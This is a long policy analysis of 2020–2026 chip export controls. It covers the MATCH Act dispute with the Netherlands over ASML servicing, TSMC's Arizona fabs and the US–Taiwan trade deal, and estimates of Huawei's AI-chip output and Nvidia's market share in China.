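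Estimates differ on what would happen without this service. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the machines would stop working within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that the share of usable chips would begin to fall after 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk itself expects less disruption, because most of the engineers are Chinese employees or contractors whom the factories could hire. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers that produce the light, though ChinaTalk mentions a Beijing company that might supply them. Losing service would probably lower the factories' output well before it closed them.

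### The MATCH Act: an offer with a deadline

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require the US government to close these differences. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts describes the Act's aim as stopping adversaries from buying essential chipmaking equipment that they cannot build themselves.

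Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments would list the equipment and the Chinese factories to be covered. The list would have to include all DUV immersion machines, which can make finer patterns than any machines except EUV ones. The departments would start negotiating with allied supplier countries at once, and after 150 days they would have to certify for each country either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, Commerce would have to control that country's equipment itself.

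Commerce would do this by using very broad definitions. The bill would lower the usual 25 per cent threshold for American content to zero, and would also cover machines containing a chip presumed to be made with American technology. Commerce could also restrict components. ASML gets light sources from Cymer, its San Diego subsidiary, so Washington could forbid their use in machines bound for China.

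If an ally adopted its own controls, Commerce could lift the American ones, but it would have to restore them within 60 days of a finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. BIS used the same sequence for the two ASML models, but here it would apply to almost a whole industry and leave the president much less discretion.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a different text in April. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) presents it as a way to keep China from making its own advanced chips for years. The two versions pursue the same policy, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and would expire. ChinaTalk nonetheless considers the versions identical in substance.

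| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House committee text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing at covered Chinese plants | Licence needed, refused as a matter of policy | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the Senate's deadline would fall on 19 May 2027, or on 17 August with the full extension. The House text would give allies until 17 August, or 16 October with its extension. Hindustan Times reports allies would have eight months, which fits either the House's ordinary deadline or the Senate's extended one.

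The Senate bill would exempt existing plants in China from its countrywide controls if companies from outside China and the other countries of concern continue to own and operate them. Samsung's Xi'an plant would therefore remain under its annual BIS licence. The bill would give South Korean companies a reason not to sell their Chinese plants to local buyers, because the plants would then lose the exemption.

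By early December, negotiators had softened the provision on servicing. Eastland reports that ASML and others would need US permission to maintain restricted machines but would no longer face an outright ban. Both April texts already had a licence procedure, so the extent of the concession depends on how BIS would judge applications. A policy of refusing them would amount to a ban, while case-by-case review would let BIS set conditions, such as a report on which machines are running and what the plant makes, which it would not get under a ban.

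The Dutch government rejected the concession. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, still wants to stop the bill and would consider how to oppose its application if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, which relays a Bloomberg report. In November his government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch say they prefer to decide on exports case by case, and the European Union has also objected. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

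ASML has a good deal to lose. IO+ puts China's share of its 2025 revenue at 33 per cent, and Eastland reports that the company expects about 20 per cent for 2026. IO+ also quotes ASML's finance chief as warning that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That would be nearly three-quarters of its expected revenue from China, so the estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines. The Dutch objection is also about control over export policy. If the government lets Washington decide what its most valuable company may repair, it gives up part of that control, and it can't be sure that the next demand will concern China.

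### Do four more governments make the leverage stronger?

None of the Taiwanese, South Korean, Dutch or Japanese measures described here requires anyone to check or report where an AI chip is after delivery. Exporters declare the buyer and intended use before shipment, which is a form of end-use attestation, and individual licences may contain further conditions that the governments don't publish. Japan has a precedent in machine tools, where manufacturers fit some products with sensors that lock the machine if someone moves it without permission, partly to satisfy export controls. Nobody has applied that practice to AI chips through Japan's export rules.

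Sharing control has made it easier to deny supplies. Without the Dutch government, Washington might have failed to stop the EUV sale, because US rules didn't cover the machine. Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC covers suppliers that a letter from BIS might not have deterred.

In the servicing dispute, by contrast, the Dutch and Japanese governments weakened the American policy simply by leaving their own rules unchanged. American toolmakers stopped maintaining machines in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron continued, so the plants kept running and the American companies lost the business. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC used the time to stockpile enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

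A condition on supply is more vulnerable to this than a refusal is. If one government asks for inspections and another sells a comparable product without them, the buyer will choose the second supplier. Even a buyer that accepts inspections can't be sure of its supply, because of the shared vetoes described earlier. The South African episode makes that risk less hypothetical.

The four governments have less power to obstruct location checks on Nvidia's chips than the equipment cases suggest. Nvidia can add the software in California, and ASML's licences don't affect this. A government could still forbid operators on its territory to send the results abroad, or refuse entry to American inspectors.

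Their help would matter most for chips designed outside the United States. BIS claims authority over such chips if TSMC or Samsung makes them, but it has to enforce that claim from another country. Taiwan could make location verification a condition of its own export permits, both for TSMC's chips and for servers that Taiwanese companies assemble on the island. A foreign designer who disputed American jurisdiction could not raise the same objection to Taiwan's, because the chip was made there. Taiwan might lose customers to Samsung or Intel, however, unless South Korea and the United States set the same condition.

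## 2020 to 2026: moving advanced chip production to new countries

Taiwan can set conditions on TSMC's customers mainly because most of TSMC's factories are on the island. On 15 May 2020, the day BIS cut Huawei off from those factories, TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix, Arizona. It has since raised its planned investment there to $265 billion, and it is also building in Japan and Germany with help from both governments. By December 2026, only one of its 12 planned Arizona facilities was making chips.

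### Working fabs and announced ones

TSMC's first Arizona fab has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. Its yields (the proportion of dies that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC originally planned to produce 20,000 wafers a month from 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, but production began slightly ahead of the revised date.

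The second fab will use a 3-nanometre process. TSMC (2022) promised production there in 2026 and later delayed it to 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers urged him to. By October the building was complete, and TSMC now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That date looks realistic, since TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) says it takes up to a year to go from installing machines to volume production.

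The dates for the other Arizona fabs are vaguer. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that machines should arrive at the third in September 2027. Work on the fourth has barely begun, and President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth on 4 December 2026. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei announced the latest $100 billion and said it would pay for perhaps four or more further plants, some of them for packaging. When two analysts asked for a timetable, he said he had a plan but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market. Brown, citing Bloomberg in a trade-press article, expects those plants in the 2030s.

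| Project | Process | Volume production | Earlier dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm | Since late 2024 | 2024, then 2025 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm | Target: third quarter of 2027 | 2026, then 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2 nm and its successor A16 | Target: by 2030 | |
| TSMC Japan, fab 1 | 12 to 28 nm | Since late 2024 | |
| TSMC Japan, fab 2 | 3 nm | Target: 2028 | End of 2027, with an older process |
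| TSMC Germany | 12 to 28 nm | Target: 2027, depending on demand | |
| Samsung Texas | 2 nm | Target: 2026 | 2024 |
| Intel Arizona | 18A, Intel's rival to 2 nm | Since October 2025 | |
| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | Target: 2027 | |

Two of these projects have little to do with AI chips. The German fab, which is planned to make 40,000 wafers a month, will serve carmakers and industrial companies, and TSMC is expanding its first Japanese fab for image sensors.

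Samsung, Intel and Rapidus could eventually give designers an alternative to TSMC. Samsung delayed its fab in Taylor, Texas, for lack of customers, then signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla in July 2025. Intel uses its 18A process mainly for its own processors. It has delayed its Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or later, and said in 2025 that it might abandon its next process if no large outside customer wanted it. Rapidus, which Japan's government and Japanese companies set up in 2022, has made test transistors but has never produced a chip in volume. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a designer changing foundries needs about five years to prepare a product with the new foundry and build up production. He has an interest in saying so, but Samsung's and Intel's trouble in finding customers supports his claim.

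### How much AI chip production has moved?

TSMC does not publish the share of its AI chips that comes from Arizona. Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Arizona wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, so at least some AI dies are made there. But customers at the December ceremony described other kinds of chips. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) reports that AMD had shipped millions of server processors made in Arizona and that Apple expected more than 100 million chips from there in 2026.

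About 640 chips of 100 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so Apple's 100 million chips a year would need about 13,000 wafers a month. That is nearly two-thirds of the capacity TSMC first planned for the fab, which suggests there is little room for anything else. The real share may be lower, because some Apple chips are smaller and TSMC may have expanded the fab since.

Taiwan's economics ministry has estimated that by 2030 the United States will have about 15 per cent of the two countries' combined capacity at 5 nanometres and below. The present share is probably well under that. The share of finished AI chips made entirely in the United States is probably close to zero, because the dies still have to go abroad for packaging and memory.

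A small share of wafers can still produce many AI chips. A wafer holds about 63 dies the size of the H200's, so the 880,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for China would need about 14,000 wafers if all were H200s and every die worked. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month could produce that many in less than a month. The first Arizona fab has a suitable process for the H200, but no neighbouring plant can join the dies to their memory.

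### Packaging and memory

Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia die in Phoenix, flies it to Taiwan, packages it there with HBM from South Korea, and ships the finished chip to a server maker. The die is of US origin, so American export rules continue to apply to it abroad without any need for the foreign direct product rule. But because the finished chip is exported from Taiwan, Taiwan's government can still require a permit, demand a statement about the buyer or hold the shipment.

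The United States has little advanced packaging capacity. According to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026), TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had begun early construction of its first advanced packaging plant in the country. Amkor broke ground on another in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to start production in 2028. Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico, and its technology could in principle join TSMC's Arizona dies to memory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed the competition, saying TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

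Memory will take longer to move. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, but with memory dies from South Korea. Micron is American but makes its HBM mainly in Japan and Taiwan. So even with a packaging plant nearby, the Phoenix fab would depend for some years on memory that another government could withhold.

### Grants, shares and tariffs

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for companies that build chip plants in the United States. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) puts TSMC's award at up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for its first three fabs. In return, recipients must agree not to substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, the kind of promise the US government otherwise obtains by threatening to withhold supplies.

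The grant covers only a small part of the cost of manufacturing abroad. TSMC forecast that overseas fabs will reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of its October call. At the quarterly revenue of $46.7 billion it had just reported, that is $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion a quarter, which would add up to more than the whole grant in about a year.

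In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money that Intel had been awarded but had not yet received. The government has no seat on the board, but it may buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. This option makes it harder for Intel to sell the factories but does not bring in the customers they need. The stake also gives the government a financial interest in a company that BIS regulates.

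Tariffs have so far worked mostly as a threat. The United States has charged 25 per cent on certain advanced chips since January 2026, but chips for American data centres are exempt, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants a broad tariff that would spare companies committed to manufacturing in the United States. That tariff had not appeared by 26 November, according to Taiwan's economics ministry in 聯合新聞網's *美232半導體關稅* (2026). The US Trade Representative proposed separate tariffs on 25 November, but they leave out chips and servers, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s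 what isn’t*.

### The US–Taiwan agreement

The threat of a tariff shaped the January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government will guarantee another $250 billion in credit. The United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent. The companies' investment includes $100 billion that TSMC had already promised in 2025, so it overlaps with the Arizona figures.

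Chipmakers that build in the United States can import more chips without paying a future chip tariff. The limit is 2.5 times the new capacity during construction, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (2026), and 1.5 times once the plant is finished, according to Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ και ΤαΪβάν έκλεισαν συμφωνία για επενδύσεις 250 δισ. δολαρίων*. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could bring in 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. If it then sold those 30,000 and the fab's 20,000 in the United States, the fab would supply 40 per cent of the total.

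Lutnick has named the same percentage as a target, but for Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production. Hunnicutt's *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal* quotes his aim of bringing 40 per cent of it to the United States, with a tariff of probably 100 per cent for companies that did not build there. Taiwan never accepted this. Its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan aims to be strategic AI partner in US tariff deal* (2026) that he did not know how anyone had calculated the figure. His ministry expects Taiwan to keep about 80 per cent of the two countries' combined capacity at 5 nanometres and below in 2036. Vice-premier Cheng Li-chiun, who negotiated the agreement, describes it as building in America rather than moving production there, and in February she called a 40 per cent shift impossible.

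Taiwan would have more leverage under its own forecast than under Lutnick's target. By the earlier cost formula, with σ = 3, it could raise a buyer's costs by 124 per cent under the forecast, but by only 58 per cent under the target.

The two sides also disagree about why TSMC is expanding. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the July announcement as a result of the agreement, while TSMC credits demand from its American customers. Both probably played a part. Demand explains why TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan, but not why it would put so many others where production costs more. State subsidies still matter. Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday* reports that TSMC has told Texas officials a property-tax reduction would decide whether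 it builds a $22.6 billion fab in the state.

### What a government gains with a factory

A host government can send inspectors into a fab, obtain its records, stop its exports and, in an emergency, take it over. These powers are territorial, so they pass to the new host government when production moves to another country. A fab's dependence on foreign machines, designs and materials stays much the same wherever it is located.

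| What an AI chip or its fab needs | Who can withhold it | Does this change when the fab moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate and export | Host government | Yes |
| Lithography machines, parts and servicing | The Netherlands | No |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | United States and Japan | No |
| Nvidia's designs and keys | United States | No |
| HBM | Mainly South Korea | Only if memory plants move too |
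| TSMC's processes and experienced engineers | Taiwan | Partly |
| Rare-earth materials in the machines | China | No |

Building chip plants in Arizona does not protect TSMC from Chinese export restrictions on rare earths. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) cites a Reuters report that TSMC has begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth components because those restrictions could interrupt supplies.

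Moving production to the United States would give Washington power at Taiwan's expense, but less than one might expect from the sums invested. Congress can already order Nvidia to add location checks, wherever its chips are made, so the new power would be mainly over foreign designers. A British designer whose chips came from Phoenix could not dispute American jurisdiction, and BIS could question the fab's staff without asking Taipei. The United States would also be harder to coerce, since a blockade of Taiwan or a Taiwanese export ban would no longer stop all its supplies. Taiwan would keep some influence through TSMC, whose headquarters and most experienced engineers are there, because a fab's operator controls much of the knowledge needed to keep it working. Wei has said TSMC would have to operate any factory it shared with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip project in Texas, while Musk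 wants to run his own plants.

If packaging were also done in Arizona, fewer governments could interrupt the chip supply of a cloud company in Jakarta, so an American promise of chips in return for inspections would be more credible. But the company would have fewer alternative suppliers if Washington later added conditions, which gives it a stronger reason to support a rival supplier now.

Spreading production among allies would weaken the leverage each government gets from having fabs on its territory. If Taiwan, the United States, Japan and South Korea each made a quarter of the world's AI dies, no government could cut off a buyer by closing only its own country's fabs to it. All four would have to agree, and each would be tempted to attract orders by asking buyers fewer questions. Control over chipmaking equipment would still provide leverage, because every fab would need Dutch lithography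 machines and American tools. Washington could use that leverage to impose a common minimum requirement, such as proof of who designed each die, though the host countries might resent this as much as the Dutch resent the MATCH Act. Japan would gain the most leverage if Rapidus succeeded, because Rapidus is a Japanese company producing in Japan, while Taiwan can also influence TSMC's Japanese fab through its parent company.

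A fab in a state outside any agreement with Washington would be the hardest to control. That state could refuse inspectors and forbid the operator to report its customers. American, Dutch and Japanese officials would have most influence before the machines arrived, when they could make export licences conditional on access to the site. Afterwards they could withhold parts and servicing, but by one estimate for ASML's machines in China, output might not fall for a year or more. In a year, a fab making 20,000 wafers a month could produce 240,000 wafers, enough for up to 15 million H200-sized dies. In practice it would make far fewer, because of defects and shortages of chemicals, and it would need somebody to supply the memory. The better protection is to agree on inspection rights before delivering the machines. (China's own fabs are a separate case, since they already exist.)

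So far, the leading-edge projects are in the United States and Japan, which both already control part of the supply chain. The third case is still hypothetical, and Taiwan's authority over TSMC's foreign investments makes it less likely.

### More sites to supervise

Moving production also increases the number of sites that officials would have to watch. Observer counts nearly 20 TSMC fabs and packaging plants under development. A team of six at each of 20 sites, the minimum expected for ZTE's compliance coordinator, would cost about $29 million a year in total at the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 a person. That is less than 0.05 per cent of the $60 billion or more that TSMC is investing in 2026. Travel, secure offices and specialist pay could raise the cost several times over, but it would still be small for the industry.

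The harder problems are access and record-keeping. Inspectors in Arizona, Kumamoto and Tainan would work under three legal systems and handle commercial secrets that each host wants to protect. If dies from one country go to a second for packaging and receive memory from a third, inspectors must compare three sets of records to know whether any dies have disappeared. A single site with both a fab and a packaging plant would be easier to check than two separate ones, even if it made more chips.

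TSMC already does some checks on the data centres that will use its chips. Wei said in July that it looks at their progress, location and equipment, and by October it was sending teams to American sites to check construction and power supplies. TSMC does this to avoid making chips that end up in storage, and visiting a half-built data centre does not identify its eventual users. But these checks show that a foundry can learn more about where its chips are going when it has a commercial reason to.

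### Taiwan's fear of losing protection

Many Taiwanese call the chip industry the "sacred mountain protecting the country". The idea, also known as the silicon shield, is that the United States would defend Taiwan to keep its chips, and that China would hesitate to attack factories its own economy relies on. Opposition politicians in Taiwan's parliament fear that American fabs will hollow out the industry and weaken this protection. Trump gave them some reason for concern when he said before the December ceremony that TSMC was "moving from Taiwan" (正從台灣搬過來), but he immediately added that it would keep operating there, according to Peoplenews' *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度*.

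The fear is reasonable over the long term but overstated for the next few years. TSMC's second Arizona fab will start production nearly two years after the company began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan, and it will use an older process. The third should make 2-nanometre chips by about 2030, but TSMC plans volume production of the next full generation, A14, in 2028. Taiwan's rule that the newest processes must stay at home is meant to preserve that gap. If an American president faced a crisis before 2030, most advanced chip production and nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging would still be in Taiwan.

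How well the shield works is also uncertain. The United States supported Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and dependence on TSMC's chips could lead Washington to avoid a war as easily as to fight one. Restrictions on what TSMC may make for Chinese customers have weakened the shield's effect on Beijing, regardless of the Arizona factories, because each restriction leaves China with less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop.

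## 2020 to 2026: China's own chips and the buyers who turn to them

Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, after TSMC stopped supplying it in September 2020. SMIC has never had an EUV lithography machine, but it makes processors that Chinese companies now buy instead of Nvidia's. The more of these chips China can make, the less a Chinese buyer loses by refusing American conditions. If Huawei can export them in large numbers, buyers in other countries will be able to refuse those conditions too.

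### Printing fine lines with older machines

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a dense pattern is roughly

w = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k depends on the process, and engineers struggle to get it much below 0.28. SMIC's best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so w is about 40 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33 and the same k, w would be about 11.

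A 7-nanometre process needs lines about 20 nanometres wide. The process name is a label and doesn't measure anything on the chip. SMIC makes these lines by multiple patterning, which means forming one layer of the chip in several passes. It can print every second line and then use another mask to print the lines in between. It can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the printed line, which leaves two narrower lines of film.

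Each pass takes time on a scarce machine and adds coating, etching and cleaning steps. The passes must also line up to within a few nanometres. If each extra pass spoiled 1 per cent of the dies, 30 extra passes would leave 74 per cent of them working.

Defects ruin a larger share of large dies than of small ones, and AI processors use large dies. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. If defects were equally common on an 800-square-millimetre die, only 12 per cent of those dies would work. By the same calculation, the yield would be 18 per cent at 665 square millimetres, about the die size in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. It would be 35 per cent at 400 square millimetres, about the die size in its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably made the dies smaller because SMIC could not produce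 enough good large ones. SMIC's actual yields are not public.

SMIC's newest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips. Even so, SMIC may have enough capacity for Huawei. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. It calculated that Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000 of those.

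### Memory as the tighter limit

Huawei also needs HBM, which China has only begun to make in volume. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on what smugglers can bring in and what two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, can make.

The shortage has already changed Huawei's designs. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, with memory that is probably not HBM and has half the speed of the 910C's. This version is intended for the stage at which an AI model reads a user's request, when arithmetic matters more than memory. Huawei keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it planned to release in the last quarter of 2026.

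Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of these chips would contain Chinese HBM, and a third would contain foreign HBM that US rules are meant to keep out of China. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because they rest partly on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

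### Will China make its own lithography machines?

China has a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* cites a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

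A working chip would still leave China well behind ASML, whose machines print well over a hundred wafers an hour. The light source and the mirrors are both obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports an output of 15 watts, compared with several hundred watts in ASML's production machines. Chinese institutes also cannot yet make mirrors as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML in Germany. Analysts cited by the *Wall Street Journal* think catching up with existing EUV technology will take at least ten years and perhaps fifty, according to 世界新聞網's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*.

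Chinese DUV machines are closer to use. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Chinese factories already have at least 340 foreign ones, so the new machines would add little capacity, but they would give SMIC a backup if the MATCH Act stopped ASML from servicing the foreign ones. The Chinese machines may still need foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the leading Chinese design uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

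### Huawei's output in 2026

The 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. An Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, so 1.07 million of them equal roughly 540,000 H100s, and the 910Cs account for the rest. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year. Huawei's output would be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper extreme of the uncertainty range.

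Other estimates are lower or similar. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses a median case and a deliberately high one. The Hudson Institute cites figures from the Institute for Progress, which counts in units of Nvidia's B300. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* considers only Huawei's newest chips.

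| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | Share of American computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Under 4% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4–5% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress | Equal to 62,000–160,000 B300s | 1–2% of all US output |
| Perry World House | 750,000, newest type only | Under 1% of US competitors' |

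The estimates disagree partly because they include different things. The Institute for Progress compares Huawei with all American output, while McGuire and Epoch AI compare it with Nvidia alone. A B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so the Institute for Progress range equals about 210,000 to 550,000 H100s, well below Epoch AI's figure.

The rest comes from uncertainty about parts that Huawei obtained secretly. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. Some of the gap comes from dies that TSMC had made for a front company, which a count of only SMIC's dies would have missed. An analyst could also easily count a 910C's two dies as two chips.

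All these figures are based on the chips' specifications. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100 in practice, though its specifications suggest about 80 per cent. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. In 2026, however, DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, and large Chinese cloud companies ordered more of them.

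Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, wants to ship about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Bloomberg sources cited by TrendForce. Like Huawei, it depends on the same foundry and the same scarce memory.

### Where the figure of 572,000 comes from

Opponents of new chip controls often point to Huawei's growth. In an article for Townhall, the former congressman Todd Tiahrt writes that China is "flooding the market" and that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. He gives no source, but the number comes from a report by the market research firm IDC. Reuters saw the report, and Baptista and Che describe it in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

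IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in those six months. Huawei shipped 572,000 of them (28 per cent), up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia shipped 678,000 (34 per cent), 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

The figure is credible as a count of units, and it fits Epoch AI's estimate if Huawei speeds up in the second half of the year. It gives less support to Cambricon's target, because Cambricon's 5 per cent share is about 100,000 chips and the company would have to ship four times as many in the second half to meet the target.

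All 572,000 chips went to buyers in China, so they aren't evidence that China is flooding any foreign market. They had the combined computing power of only about 290,000 to 450,000 H100s, depending on the mix of models.

Other estimates of Nvidia's share are very different. The investment bank Bernstein puts it at 8 per cent of sales, or about $2 billion a year, according to 莊 in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*. Jensen Huang has said it is zero. Bernstein counts revenue from sales that comply with US rules, while IDC counts units and may include sales that do not comply. Both low figures are hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in China in the three months to October 2026, though part of that may have come from chips for uses other than AI data centres. Nvidia has clearly lost a large part of the market but still holds some of it.

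### Did tracking drive Chinese buyers away?

Beijing publicly objected to location tracking just before it began to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and asked about possible backdoors in its made-for-China H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. In September the same regulator told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to end all tests and orders of another made-for-China Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in TRT World's *Huawei unveils new tech for AI as US imposes curbs*. Later, Beijing required companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed.

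Some evidence points to motives other than tracking for the ban, although the order of events suggests that tracking caused it. Neither chip had a location check at the time. TRT World reports that Nvidia was still showing its optional software privately in December 2025 and planned to start with chips newer than the H20. Beijing was therefore reacting to a bill in Congress and to what American experts had said was possible.

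Officials also had a reason they did not give in public. Howard Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep the country dependent on American technology. Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and other senior officials found the remark insulting. Regulators then privately asked companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips while publicly raising security concerns. Ding reportedly told large AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor.

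McGuire thinks Beijing almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The later approval of the H200 fits his reading, but Beijing's reluctance to let companies take delivery of it does not, because a government that only wanted better chips would have accepted them. Industrial policy explains the refusal better, since Huawei loses an order whenever a Chinese company buys an Nvidia chip. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that China could not let others decide whether to sell it chips (Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*).

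American export bans had the largest effect, because they kept Nvidia's best products out of China regardless of Chinese policy. According to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*, Bernstein expected Nvidia to have 30 to 35 per cent of the Chinese market in 2026 if H200 sales went ahead and 8 per cent if they did not. Permission to sell that one older chip would therefore have given Nvidia about another quarter of the market. The forecast doesn't separate an American refusal from a Chinese one, and by 2026 both governments were obstructing sales.

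The H200 is the best evidence that Nvidia lost sales because of the conditions themselves. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* attributes the blocked deliveries to customs disputes and to Washington's demands for control over how buyers used the chips. The published terms did not mention location checks. End-use conditions may therefore have contributed to these sales failing, while the case against location tracking rests mainly on Chinese officials' public statements.

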